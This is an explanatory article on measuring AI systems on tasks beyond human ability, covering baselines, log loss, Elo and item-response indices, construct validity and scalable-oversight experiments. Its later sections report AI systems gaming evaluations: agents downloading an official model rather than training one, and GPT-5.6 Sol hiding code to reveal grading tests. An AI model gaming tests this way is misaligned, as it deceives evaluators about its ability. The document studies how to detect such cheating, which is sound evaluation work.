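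The untrained model's score of 4.5 is a very low starting point, because a model that can't follow instructions fails most tests regardless of what information it has learned. Running a standard training script for the same ten hours without an agent would show how much of the 79% required skill from the agent.

The rise from 23.2% in March to 36.5% in November also doesn't measure the year's progress, because the November figure is for only one base model. A record score depends on both the agent's model and the software around it. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several projects that raised PostTrainBench results by giving the agent a more structured way to work, such as explicit steps for planning, data preparation and logging.

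In some runs, the agent downloaded an official model instead of training its own. An agent that did this every time would match the official score, so a result very close to that score is worth checking.

Human records are also harder to beat when people had more time to set them. *ALE-Bench* (2025) uses optimisation problems from past contests on AtCoder, a Japanese programming site. Some contests lasted 4 hours and others more than 300. The winner of a four-hour contest might have done much better with another week, so a system that beats the winning score has only beaten what a good programmer can do in an afternoon.

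### When a small improvement matters

The size of an improvement over a record is hard to interpret by itself. In 2024, mathematicians lowered the best known exponent for multiplying large matrices from 2.371552 to 2.371339. The exponent describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrix. Nobody has ruled out an exponent of 2, so the improvement was less than 0.1% of what might be possible. It has no practical use, because such methods are only faster on matrices too large for any computer. Specialists still value it because any further reduction is hard to find after decades of work.

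An AI system that makes a program 50% faster may have done nothing remarkable if nobody had tried to speed it up before. But a 1% gain in a library that runs on millions of machines may save a lot of money, if the gain is real. Running times often vary by more than 1% between runs, so the designer should time the original and the faster version many times on the same machine.

Anyone who reports a new record should say how large the gain is compared with measurement error, how much improvement a proven bound allows, and how hard people had tried before. In HorizonMath's difference triangle problem, for example, the record is 112 and the proven lower bound is 105. A reduction to 111 would cover a seventh of the remaining distance, or more if 105 is not achievable.

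### Predicting the next word

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Any text can serve as a test, and the text itself supplies the answers. The usual measure is the log loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 q_i$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *q*ᵢ is the probability the system gave to the token that actually came next. A lower *L* is better. A token given a probability of 1/2 contributes one bit, and one given a probability of 1/8 contributes three. Researchers often report the perplexity instead, which is 2 to the power *L*. A perplexity of 8 means the system is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

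Differences in log loss have a clear meaning without any human score. If one system's loss is one bit per token lower than another's, it gives the correct token twice as much probability on average (using a geometric mean). For this comparison, the two systems must divide text into tokens in the same way, or the researcher must convert both losses to bits per character.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) also tested people on this task in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*. Sixty people read passages of web text and made 18,530 guesses at the next token. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model by current standards, beat every participant. Practice did little to help, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each still scored between 26% and 32%.

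Part of the gap comes from the unnatural way models split text into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably but did not disappear.

Log loss is harder to measure in people, because nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. The team instead showed 54 people the true next token beside one suggested by a small model, and asked how likely each was. From the answers, it estimated that people's log loss was worse than that of GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). This is weaker evidence than the guessing experiment. The estimation method tends to underestimate the loss, which favours people, but participants could choose only 11 probabilities and some found the scoring confusing, which counts against them.

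The lowest possible log loss is unknown. No reader of "She ordered a cup of" can be certain what comes next, however much they know about English. The expected loss is therefore the sum of two parts:

$$L = H + D$$

*H* is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor, and *D* is the avoidable loss added by the system's own errors. A test measures only their sum, so we can't tell from the losses how much of the avoidable part a new model has removed. Suppose it lowers the loss from 3.0 bits to 2.9. It has removed a fifth of the avoidable loss if *H* is 2.5, but two-thirds if *H* is 2.85.

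A better log loss also doesn't show that a system is better at anything else. Shlegeris and colleagues note that people write more coherent text than GPT-2 even though they are worse at predicting tokens, because a writer needs only one good continuation while a predictor has to estimate the probability of every possible one. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models that beat people at token prediction may still be poor at planning, and that their advantage may come partly from knowing more facts.

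### Ratings from games between systems

Once people can no longer judge the moves, chess engines can still play one another. As Manheim notes, a grandmaster who played against two engines might not be able to tell a slightly superhuman one from a far stronger one, but a match between the engines would. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for human players, turns such results into ratings. Player A's expected score against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

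$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where *R* is each player's rating. If A leads by 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316. The expected score is 1/1.316, or 76%.

After each game, each player's rating changes by a fixed multiple of the difference between their actual and expected scores. If A's expected score is 0.76 and the game is a draw, which counts as 0.5, the difference is 0.26. With a multiple of 10, A loses 2.6 points and B gains 2.6.

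The Bradley–Terry model, which researchers often use to compare AI systems, fits all the results at once. It gives each system a strength *β*, and the probability that A beats B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}}$$

This is the same curve in other units. A difference of 200 Elo points equals a difference of about 1.15 in *β*.

Both formulas use only the difference between two ratings. Ratings of 1,200 and 1,000 predict a score of 76% for the higher-rated player, and so do ratings of 3,200 and 3,000. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any prediction. A rating of 3,000 therefore has no meaning unless the reader knows who else is on the list.

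Ratings can rise above the human level. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human chess rating, 2,882, in 2014, while the best engines have ratings above 3,600 on computer rating lists. According to Manheim, engines took about a decade after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 to pull far ahead of the best human players.

The engine's rating of 3,600 and Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882 come from separate pools of players, so the formula's figure of about 98% for the engine's expected score against him isn't reliable. Engines seldom play rated games against people, and the results within each pool don't determine the gap between the two scales. If the organisers of a computer list lowered every rating by 200 points, the list would fit the engines' results as well as before.

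### Draws and closed pools

A score of 76% may mean 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The difference matters at the highest level, where most games from the normal starting position are drawn. If the better of two engines wins 2 games out of 100 and draws the other 98, it scores 51% and leads by only 7 Elo points, even though its error rate might be a tenth of its opponent's.

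Organisers of engine tournaments often avoid this by starting games from unbalanced positions, with each engine playing both sides. If the same two engines then produced 30 wins, 60 draws and 10 losses, the better one would score 60% and lead by 70 points, ten times its previous lead, though neither engine had changed. A rating gap therefore depends on the openings and time limits as well as on the players. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, even a perfect engine could not get far ahead of a rival it usually drew with.

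A closed pool can also hide differences in style. Suppose A scores 76% against B, B scores 76% against C, and C scores 76% against A. Each system averages 50%, so all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even result for every pairing, which is wrong by 26 points each time. Adding several near-copies of B to the pool would then raise A's rating and lower C's, though neither system has changed.

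Ratings are a good choice when systems can compete directly, or when a judge can say which of two answers is better but not how good either is. They support claims about rank and likely results against similar opponents, but they don't show how close the best system is to perfection. In chess, an endgame table can show this, so both are worth using.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks have no opponents, but each task can be treated as one. Marro and colleagues had AI models set questions for one another, then rated both the difficulty of each question and the strength of the models that answered. A model was expected to succeed half the time when its strength equalled the question's difficulty. Statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty together are called item response models, and they come from educational testing.

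Some scales allow comparisons between students who sat different exams. If one student scores 80% on one exam and another scores 60% on a different one, those scores alone don't show who is better. But if other students sat both exams and all did much worse on the second, the student with 60% may be the stronger one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b*:

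$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, which is its ECI, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise around that difficulty. Two benchmarks can have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes:

| Expected score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
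| ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| ECI of 145 | 49% | 48% |
| ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models with an ECI near 145, while WeirdML stays useful over a wider range.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method using 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but the method links the models through benchmarks that several of them share. The index can therefore compare models from different years that nobody tested on the same questions.

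### Why a point has no meaning by itself

The formula doesn't determine the scale. Its predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and every difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Epoch AI chose to fix the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The percentage difference between two scores depends on where the scale puts zero, so GPT-5's ECI score of 150 does not make it 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, where zero was the difficulty of a test called WinoGrande, GPT-5 scored 2.65, which is 35% higher than the 1.97 scored by the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves".

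A difference in ECI between models has meaning only in terms of benchmark scores. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record ECI of 174, 8 points above the 166 that Lee reports for Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On a benchmark where Astra scores 50%, Fable's expected score would be 65% if the slope were WeirdML's and 84% if it were ARC-AGI's. On ARC-AGI itself, both models would score close to 100%, so the difference would hardly show.

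One can also convert points into time. Epoch AI found that the best ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of recent progress. This is easier to grasp, but it still compares AI systems only with each other and doesn't show what either model can do.

Fithian contrasts the ECI with METR's time horizon, which ties ability to something outside the benchmark, the time a person needs for a task. Giving up that link let Epoch AI combine many kinds of test. When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. That conversion can't reliably translate the scores of today's strongest models into human time, because METR's tasks are now too short to measure them.

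A single number also hides differences between subjects. Lee reports that Astra's ECI is 170 on mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering. A mathematics ECI of 170 means the model does as well on those tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. Claude Fable 5.1 had a general ECI of 164, lower than Astra's, but scored higher than Astra in software engineering, with 167. The general ranking would have misled a buyer who wanted a programming assistant.

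The index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks. A developer can train for particular tests or publish only its best results, though Epoch AI reduces the effect of selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent ones. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any data. Their simple formula also assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%, so if a benchmark's highest achievable score is lower and no correction is made, a strong model can look weaker than it is.

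*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the ECI that gives better estimates of uncertainty. OpenAI's o1, for example, has an ECI of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. These intervals describe each model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose scores have no uncertainty because Epoch AI fixed them. The intervals don't account for the possibility that the benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

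Changes in the trend need particular caution. Ho and colleagues estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, but on simulated data with no acceleration, their method still reported one 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate.

### Rating a task that nobody has solved

Item response models work badly at the very top of the scale, where tasks beyond human ability are likely to be. If every system scores zero on a benchmark, the data show only that it is hard, and a difficulty of 200 fits them about as well as 300. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them.

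Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, tries to calculate difficulty before anyone has solved the task. His test, C-test ONE, asks systems to continue sequences such as H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N, the first letters of the symbols of the chemical elements. The designer starts from the rule, so the answer is known. The difficulty, in bits, depends on how much help a small reference model needs to continue the sequence:

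$$Kt = \min_p\left\{-\log_2 P(p \mid x) + \log_2 \tau\right\}$$

Here *x* is the visible part of the sequence, *p* is a hint that leads the reference model to the right continuation, *P* is the probability the model assigns to that hint after seeing *x*, and *τ* is the number of tokens it uses to work out the answer. If the hint "chemical elements" had a probability of 1 in 1,024 and the model then used 256 tokens, the difficulty would be 10 + 8 = 18 bits. In theory, each extra bit doubles the work of searching for the answer.

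The test also rejects any sequence with more than one reasonable continuation. For example, the letters a, b, b, c, c could continue with another c, if each letter appears one more time than the last, or with d, if every letter after a appears twice. With Qwen3-14B as the reference model, 51 of 151 sequences passed all the checks.

Twelve AI models then attempted the sequences. They succeeded less often on items that were harder by this measure, with a rank correlation of −0.79. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate fell to one third at about 190 bits, and the hardest item was at 380 bits, so the scale has room for stronger systems. Qwen3-14B, which rated the items, is far weaker than Sol, but Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the twelve models tested, wrote them.

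Scores depend on the reference model, so the scale is less absolute than a unit like bits suggests. With Phi-4 as the reference model, GPT-5.6 Sol fell to a third at 178 bits. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the figure was 283 bits, an extrapolation beyond that model's hardest item. Each item's rating is also an upper limit, because nobody can be sure of having found the hint that gives the lowest rating, and an examinee might see a simpler rule. Leaving out the time term gave almost the same correlation, −0.78, so the results don't confirm that the full formula is better than a simpler one. The 51 items are spread thinly over a wide range and test only one kind of reasoning.

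### Which reference point to use

| Reference point | Use it when | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Chance or a simple program | Always | How much room for improvement remains |
| Perfect result or proven bound | Someone has proved one | Ability on tasks outside the proof |
| Best known result | People or AI systems have seriously tried the task | How far the record is from the best possible result |
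| Log loss | Systems can state probabilities | How close the loss is to its minimum |
| Elo or Bradley–Terry rating | Systems can compete, or a judge can compare two answers | Quality by any standard outside the pool |
| Item response index | Many systems have taken overlapping sets of tests | What a system can do on a particular task |
| Difficulty in bits | The designer builds tasks from known rules | Difficulty for a system unlike the reference model |

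A designer should always report the score of a simple program, along with a perfect result or a bound if there is one, because together they show how much of the possible improvement a system has achieved. If neither exists, the best known result is the next choice. Ratings and indices are most useful for tracking progress over several years, when older tests have become too easy, but they are a poor basis for saying that AI has reached some absolute level.

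### What to report beside the score

The same model can get very different scores under different conditions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives GPT-6 Astra 43 on its index at the lowest of five effort settings and 57 at the highest. In September it had given the highest setting 53 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The change may reflect a revision of the index, so a report should state both the test version and the effort setting.

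**Attempts.** A system that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. A report should give the success rate for a single attempt, the number of attempts, and how the team chose which answer to count.

**Spending and time.** Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 in September, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63. OpenAI reports that, in its own simulations, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Giving the time beside each score makes the comparison much more useful. If models solve more tasks with a higher budget, as on OEIS Open, it is better to report scores at several budgets than at one.

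Readers need to know whether the system could run code, search the internet or use specialised software. A chess engine with access to endgame tables makes no errors in the positions they cover, so a tester can't use those positions to measure the engine's own ability.

A score of 62% on 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 13 points in either direction. To compare two systems, a tester should give them the same tasks and count the ones that only one system solved. If A alone solves 8 of the 50 tasks and B alone solves 4, A leads by 8 points, but two equally good systems would split those 12 tasks at least that unevenly 39% of the time.

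For a route-planning benchmark, researchers giving a full result might report that the system's routes were on average 1.8% longer than a proven lower bound across 400 maps, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 2.0%. The best published routes were 1.5% longer than the bound, and those from a program that always goes to the nearest unvisited town were 25% longer. The system made one attempt per map, with a limit of $5 and one hour, and could run Python but had no internet access or route-planning software.

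## Testing whether the score reflects the intended ability

A system that predicts 30% of die rolls correctly may have worked out how the dice move, or it may have noticed that one die is badly made and lands on 2 more often than it should. The answer key is correct and the score is the same in both cases, but the system has the ability the designer wants to measure only in the first.

### Construct validity

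*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the term construct validity for how well a benchmark score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. The construct is the ability itself, such as reasoning. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from what a system does.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks published at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

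When people can do a task themselves, they can sometimes tell from a model's answers which ability it lacked. GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, requires reading, logic and arithmetic. If a model sets out the right steps but multiplies 17 by 6 incorrectly, a reader can see that the mistake was in the arithmetic rather than the logic. Bean and colleagues suggest asking the model for a mathematical expression and having the scorer calculate its value, so that arithmetic mistakes don't affect the score.

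The answer to a die task is a single digit. Nobody can tell from a correct answer which skill produced it, because no human has the skill. If the system explained its reasoning, people who can't do the task would struggle to tell whether the explanation was true or invented.

Designers also can't try the test on people first. They would normally check that experts do better than beginners, but if everyone scores at chance, there are no experts to compare. Even a test that works well for people may not suit another kind of subject. Burden gives the example of a dog scoring zero on an intelligence test written for humans. Dogs clearly have some intelligence, but the dog fails at least partly because it can't read.

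Burden argues that the purpose of evaluation is to predict how a system will do on tasks it hasn't yet attempted. A designer can test whether a score does this without a human baseline. If a system can predict how dice will land from their motion, its score should fall when the motion is missing, rise when the task gets easier, and stay about the same on new dice.

### Removing the information that the task needs

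A negative control is a case where the ability should not affect the score. For dice, this means withholding the motion and checking that the system's score drops to chance.

The designer should first deal with favourite numbers, which becose suspected in DiceBench's results but did not test for. In a set of 600 videos with 100 rolls ending on each number, a system that ignores the videos scores 16.7% on average, whatever numbers it prefers. Three controls then look for other shortcuts:

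- **No video.** The system gets only the question. A score clearly above 16.7% means that the answers are leaking from somewhere else, such as the file names.
- **First frame only.** The system sees the die and the surface but almost nothing about how the roll will end. If it beats chance, it is probably using the appearance of the die.
- **Shuffled frames.** The system gets every frame in random order, so it sees the die's positions without seeing how one leads to the next.

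A lower score on shuffled frames doesn't prove that the system relies on motion, because the strange-looking video might confuse it either way. A better control is to show the system an ordinary video of a different roll, with the same die on the same surface, and score its answer against the result of the original roll. The system then gets normal input that lacks the relevant information.

The benchmark also needs a test that shows the system only the last visible frame. If the die has almost stopped turning, the face on top half a second before the end will often be the final one, and a system could do well just by reading it. If a system scores 24% from the last frame alone and 30% from the whole video, seeing the motion adds only 6 of the 13 points above chance.

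### Confirming that the task can be done

A positive control is a case in which the ability should show in the score. Researchers could use high-speed footage to measure each die's exact position, speed and spin at the moment the video is cut, then give those measurements to a physics simulator. If the simulator predicts 92% of the results, the motion at that moment largely determines the outcome and the answer key is sound. If it predicts only 25%, either the simulator is poor or tiny bumps in the surface determine the result, and a low score from an AI system would be weak evidence about its ability.

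The simulator's success doesn't prove that the phone video contains enough information, since the simulator had better data. But the same measurements can help explain why a system fails. If the system gets 60% right when it is given the exact measurements and 17% when it is given the video, it can predict motion but can't perceive it well enough from the video.

An even simpler positive control is to show the system the whole video, including the die at rest. If it can't read the final number, the problem is in its visual perception, so its score on the harder version doesn't measure its ability to predict.

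### Making the task harder by degrees

DiceBench cuts the last 12 frames (half a second at 24 frames per second) from the video of each roll. Removing those frames one at a time gives a series of tasks that starts with reading the number on the settled die, which a child can do, and ends with the benchmark itself.

People should score nearly 100% on the first few steps, which would show that these steps test reading and following a die. As the cut moves earlier, the human score will fall to chance. A system with more of the same ability should stay above chance at earlier cuts, and its score should fall smoothly too. If its score drops and then levels off well above chance, the system is probably using something other than the die's motion.

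This series can also give a more useful result than a percentage. Burden distinguishes performance, how well a system does on a particular test, from capability, the property that explains its performance. A maze solver's capability might be the largest maze it can reliably solve. For dice, it could be the earliest cut at which the system still gets half the rolls right. If that cut is 0.3 seconds before the dice stop for the system and 0.1 seconds for people, the system can predict rolls three times as far ahead. The designer can then compare the system with people, even though no person can do the original task.

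### New dice and related tests

A system that understands how dice roll should be able to handle dice and surfaces it hasn't seen before. Some drop in the score is acceptable if the new surface makes rolls less predictable, which the simulator can check. A stricter test uses dice with the numbers in unusual places. Opposite faces of a standard die add up to seven, so a system can work out the hidden numbers from the visible ones. With an unusual die, the video can show all six faces before the roll, and the system then has to keep track of where each number is.

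The benchmark should also rank systems similarly to other tests of the same ability (convergent validity), and its rankings should agree less with those from tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out these two standard requirements, which come from psychology. For example, scores on the die task should track scores for predicting where a bouncing ball will stop more closely than they track history exam scores.

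This check needs a fair number of systems, because with only four, two unrelated tests would produce the same ranking by chance one time in 24. The second requirement is also hard to satisfy, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Agreement with other tests is therefore weaker evidence than the controls, which change one thing at a time.

### Two systems with the same score

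The table shows invented results for two systems that both score 30% on the benchmark. The designer used 600 videos and balanced the numbers across the whole set but not for each die.

| Test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole video, with the die at rest | 99% | 99% |
| Cut 0.1 seconds before rest | 90% | 86% |
| Cut 0.25 seconds before rest | 55% | 36% |
| **Cut 0.5 seconds before rest (the benchmark)** | **30%** | **30%** |
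| Cut 1 second before rest | 18% | 30% |
| Benchmark with shuffled frames | 20% | 30% |
| Benchmark with the first frame only | 17% | 29% |
| Benchmark with no video | 17% | 16% |
| A different roll of the same die | 17% | 30% |
| Benchmark with new dice and surfaces | 27% | 17% |

Each percentage has a margin of error of at most 4 points. System A's results support the intended interpretation, because the system needs the motion of the particular roll and does nearly as well on new dice. System B does as well from one frame as from the whole video and drops to chance on new dice, because it has learned which number each die favours. Balancing the numbers separately for each die would have removed this advantage.

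System A may have learned a rule of thumb, such as that a slowly turning die usually ends on the next face, instead of calculating trajectories as a physicist would. Either method counts as predicting dice from video, but a claim that the system understands mechanics would need further tests.

### Finding an old answer instead of a new one

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed them as open, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted his post. As The Decoder explains, "open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution.

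Weil presented a result about searching the literature as one about discovering mathematics. A verifier that checked only whether the solutions were correct would not have caught this mistake, because it concerned which ability the solutions demonstrated. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke more accurately describe the work as locating published solutions to ten problems and partial results on ten others, which is valuable in itself. Bloom knows these problems as well as anyone and had missed the papers, so this is reasonable evidence that GPT-5 was unusually good at finding forgotten results.

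The same mistake recurred on Christmas morning 2025, when Kevin Barreto posted what he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that within hours another user found the answer in a 1977 paper by Erdős. Barreto and Liam Price had more success in January with problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof.

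*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that another Erdős problem credited to AI, number 397, had been a question in a 2012 selection test for China's mathematics olympiad team. A search for the problem's name would probably have missed the test, because the examiners had no reason to mention Erdős.

Rediscovery can account for most of a system's apparent successes. A team led by Google DeepMind used Gemini on 700 problems listed as open and reported answers to 13. Quanta Magazine counts four of these as new solutions and nine as old ones, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five as new and eight as old. On either count, treating all 13 as discoveries would overstate the result by a factor of about three.

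AI can also help to prevent known results from being counted as discoveries. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, used AI agents to check whether each problem was still open, and removed one from group theory because its answer was already in the literature. Such agents could also search the literature for each claimed solution, if they run on a different model from the one that produced it and look for the same mathematics under other names. If they found nothing, the solution would be more likely to be new, though this wouldn't prove it.

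The 2025 episode is also a poor guide to what newer systems can do. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced ten results from Astra with formal proofs in August 2026, and that Bloom called them "big news".

### Exploiting the test

A system can also get the right result by breaking the rules. METR (2026) detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. Sol sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would be used to grade it.

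METR then had to decide how to count those attempts. The choice changed its estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, by a factor of more than 20:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

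The estimates differ because they count cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts one task six times, of which two succeed honestly, one fails honestly and three succeed by cheating. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if those attempts are left out, and 83% if cheating counts as success. METR wants to know how often the model would have succeeded if it had followed the rules every time, which none of these rates measures.

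METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is a sensible rule because it gives developers no reason to tolerate cheating, but it may underestimate the ability of a model that cheated on tasks it could have done honestly. Excluding attempts that involved cheating assumes that the model cheats equally often on tasks it can do and tasks it can't. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

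METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models based on the general trend and other benchmark scores, though OpenAI had supplied those scores. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Fixing the bugs, stating the rules more clearly and rerunning the affected tasks would give a better answer. METR believes the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so a single run can't separate ability from willingness to follow the rules.

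Cheating is harder to spot on tasks beyond human ability because people expect answers they don't understand. In HorizonMath, for example, a different model would have ranked first if the disallowed formulas had counted. As a precaution, a designer can include a few tasks that have no honest solution, for example by setting HorizonMath's difference triangle problem with a limit of 104, one below the proven minimum. If the verifier accepts an answer, either the verifier is faulty or the system has tampered with it.

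### Go programs that lose to weak players

A system may pass every control, follow the rules and still fail on cases that the test didn't include. The clearest example comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) studied KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and plays far better than any person. They trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

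The adversary is not a good Go player, and amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late. Human experts have learned to use the same method without a computer. The attack also works on other strong programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

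Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, so no single rating can describe all these results. KataGo's superhuman rating still accurately predicts its results against ordinary opponents, but it doesn't support the claim that KataGo has no weaknesses a person could exploit.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair. The first, which KataGo's developer had already made, was to add examples of the attack to its training games. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it. The third was a new program with a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the weakness.

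The first two repairs worked well against the attacks that the programs had trained on. The team then trained new adversaries, with these results:

| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on examples | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on more examples | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
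| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

KataGo needs to search only about 64 positions per move to be superhuman, so it was superhuman in all these games. The adversary in the first row found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The other adversaries used new versions of the ring attack. The program with the different network also lost to ring attacks, which suggests that the network isn't the cause. The cause may be the way these programs learn by playing against themselves.

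The repairs helped somewhat. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, the original adversary beat the unrepaired version in 97% of games, and a newly trained one beat the December 2023 version in 65%. These results are from 2024, and later versions may be stronger. Anyone who had tested the repaired programs only on the old attacks would have concluded that the problem was solved.

A benchmark designer should therefore pay someone to look for failures, and report how much effort it took to find them. Failures are fairly easy to identify in Go, because the rules determine who won even when nobody understands the moves. No comparable rules determine whether a long argument in physics is correct, so a blunder as large as KataGo's could go unnoticed.

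### Experiments with weaker judges

Methods for grading superhuman answers, such as debate and criticism, also need validation. If people can't tell which answers are right, they can't directly measure how often these methods lead them to the right one. Researchers therefore test the methods in a substitute setting, where non-experts work with a model that knows more than they do. The researchers then use experts or an answer key to check whether the non-experts reached the right answer.

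Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early trial, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). ("Scalable oversight" means supervising systems that may be better at the task than their supervisors.) Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. One group had specialised exam questions, and the other had questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with five minutes to answer, too little time to read the story.

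People using the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. They caught some of its mistakes by questioning it, asking again and comparing its answers.

The trial had only five people in each group, and the team excluded one from each for doing too well. On the exam questions, the excluded person scored 84% without help, while the other four averaged 57%. The exclusion fits the design, which requires people who are weaker than the model, but it leaves only four people per task. The chatbot also did not outperform everyone it was supposed to.

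*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, of debate, with 507 participants across five experiments. Participants chose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one answer, which was sometimes wrong.

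The improvement is encouraging, but the final accuracy is low. The percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92, and guessing by coin toss would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. The starting score was below 50% partly because the team had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate clearly helped some of them change their minds, but the result doesn't show that a grader could rely on the judges' verdicts. A weighted vote among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

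Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The p-value in their own test was 1.0, so this increase isn't evidence of an effect.

Weaker AI models did not behave like the human judges. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance. This is a reason not to assume that weak models can replace human judges as easily as they did in Marro and colleagues' trial. Both models were also much more accurate than the people before debate, so they were not good substitutes for people judging questions beyond their ability.

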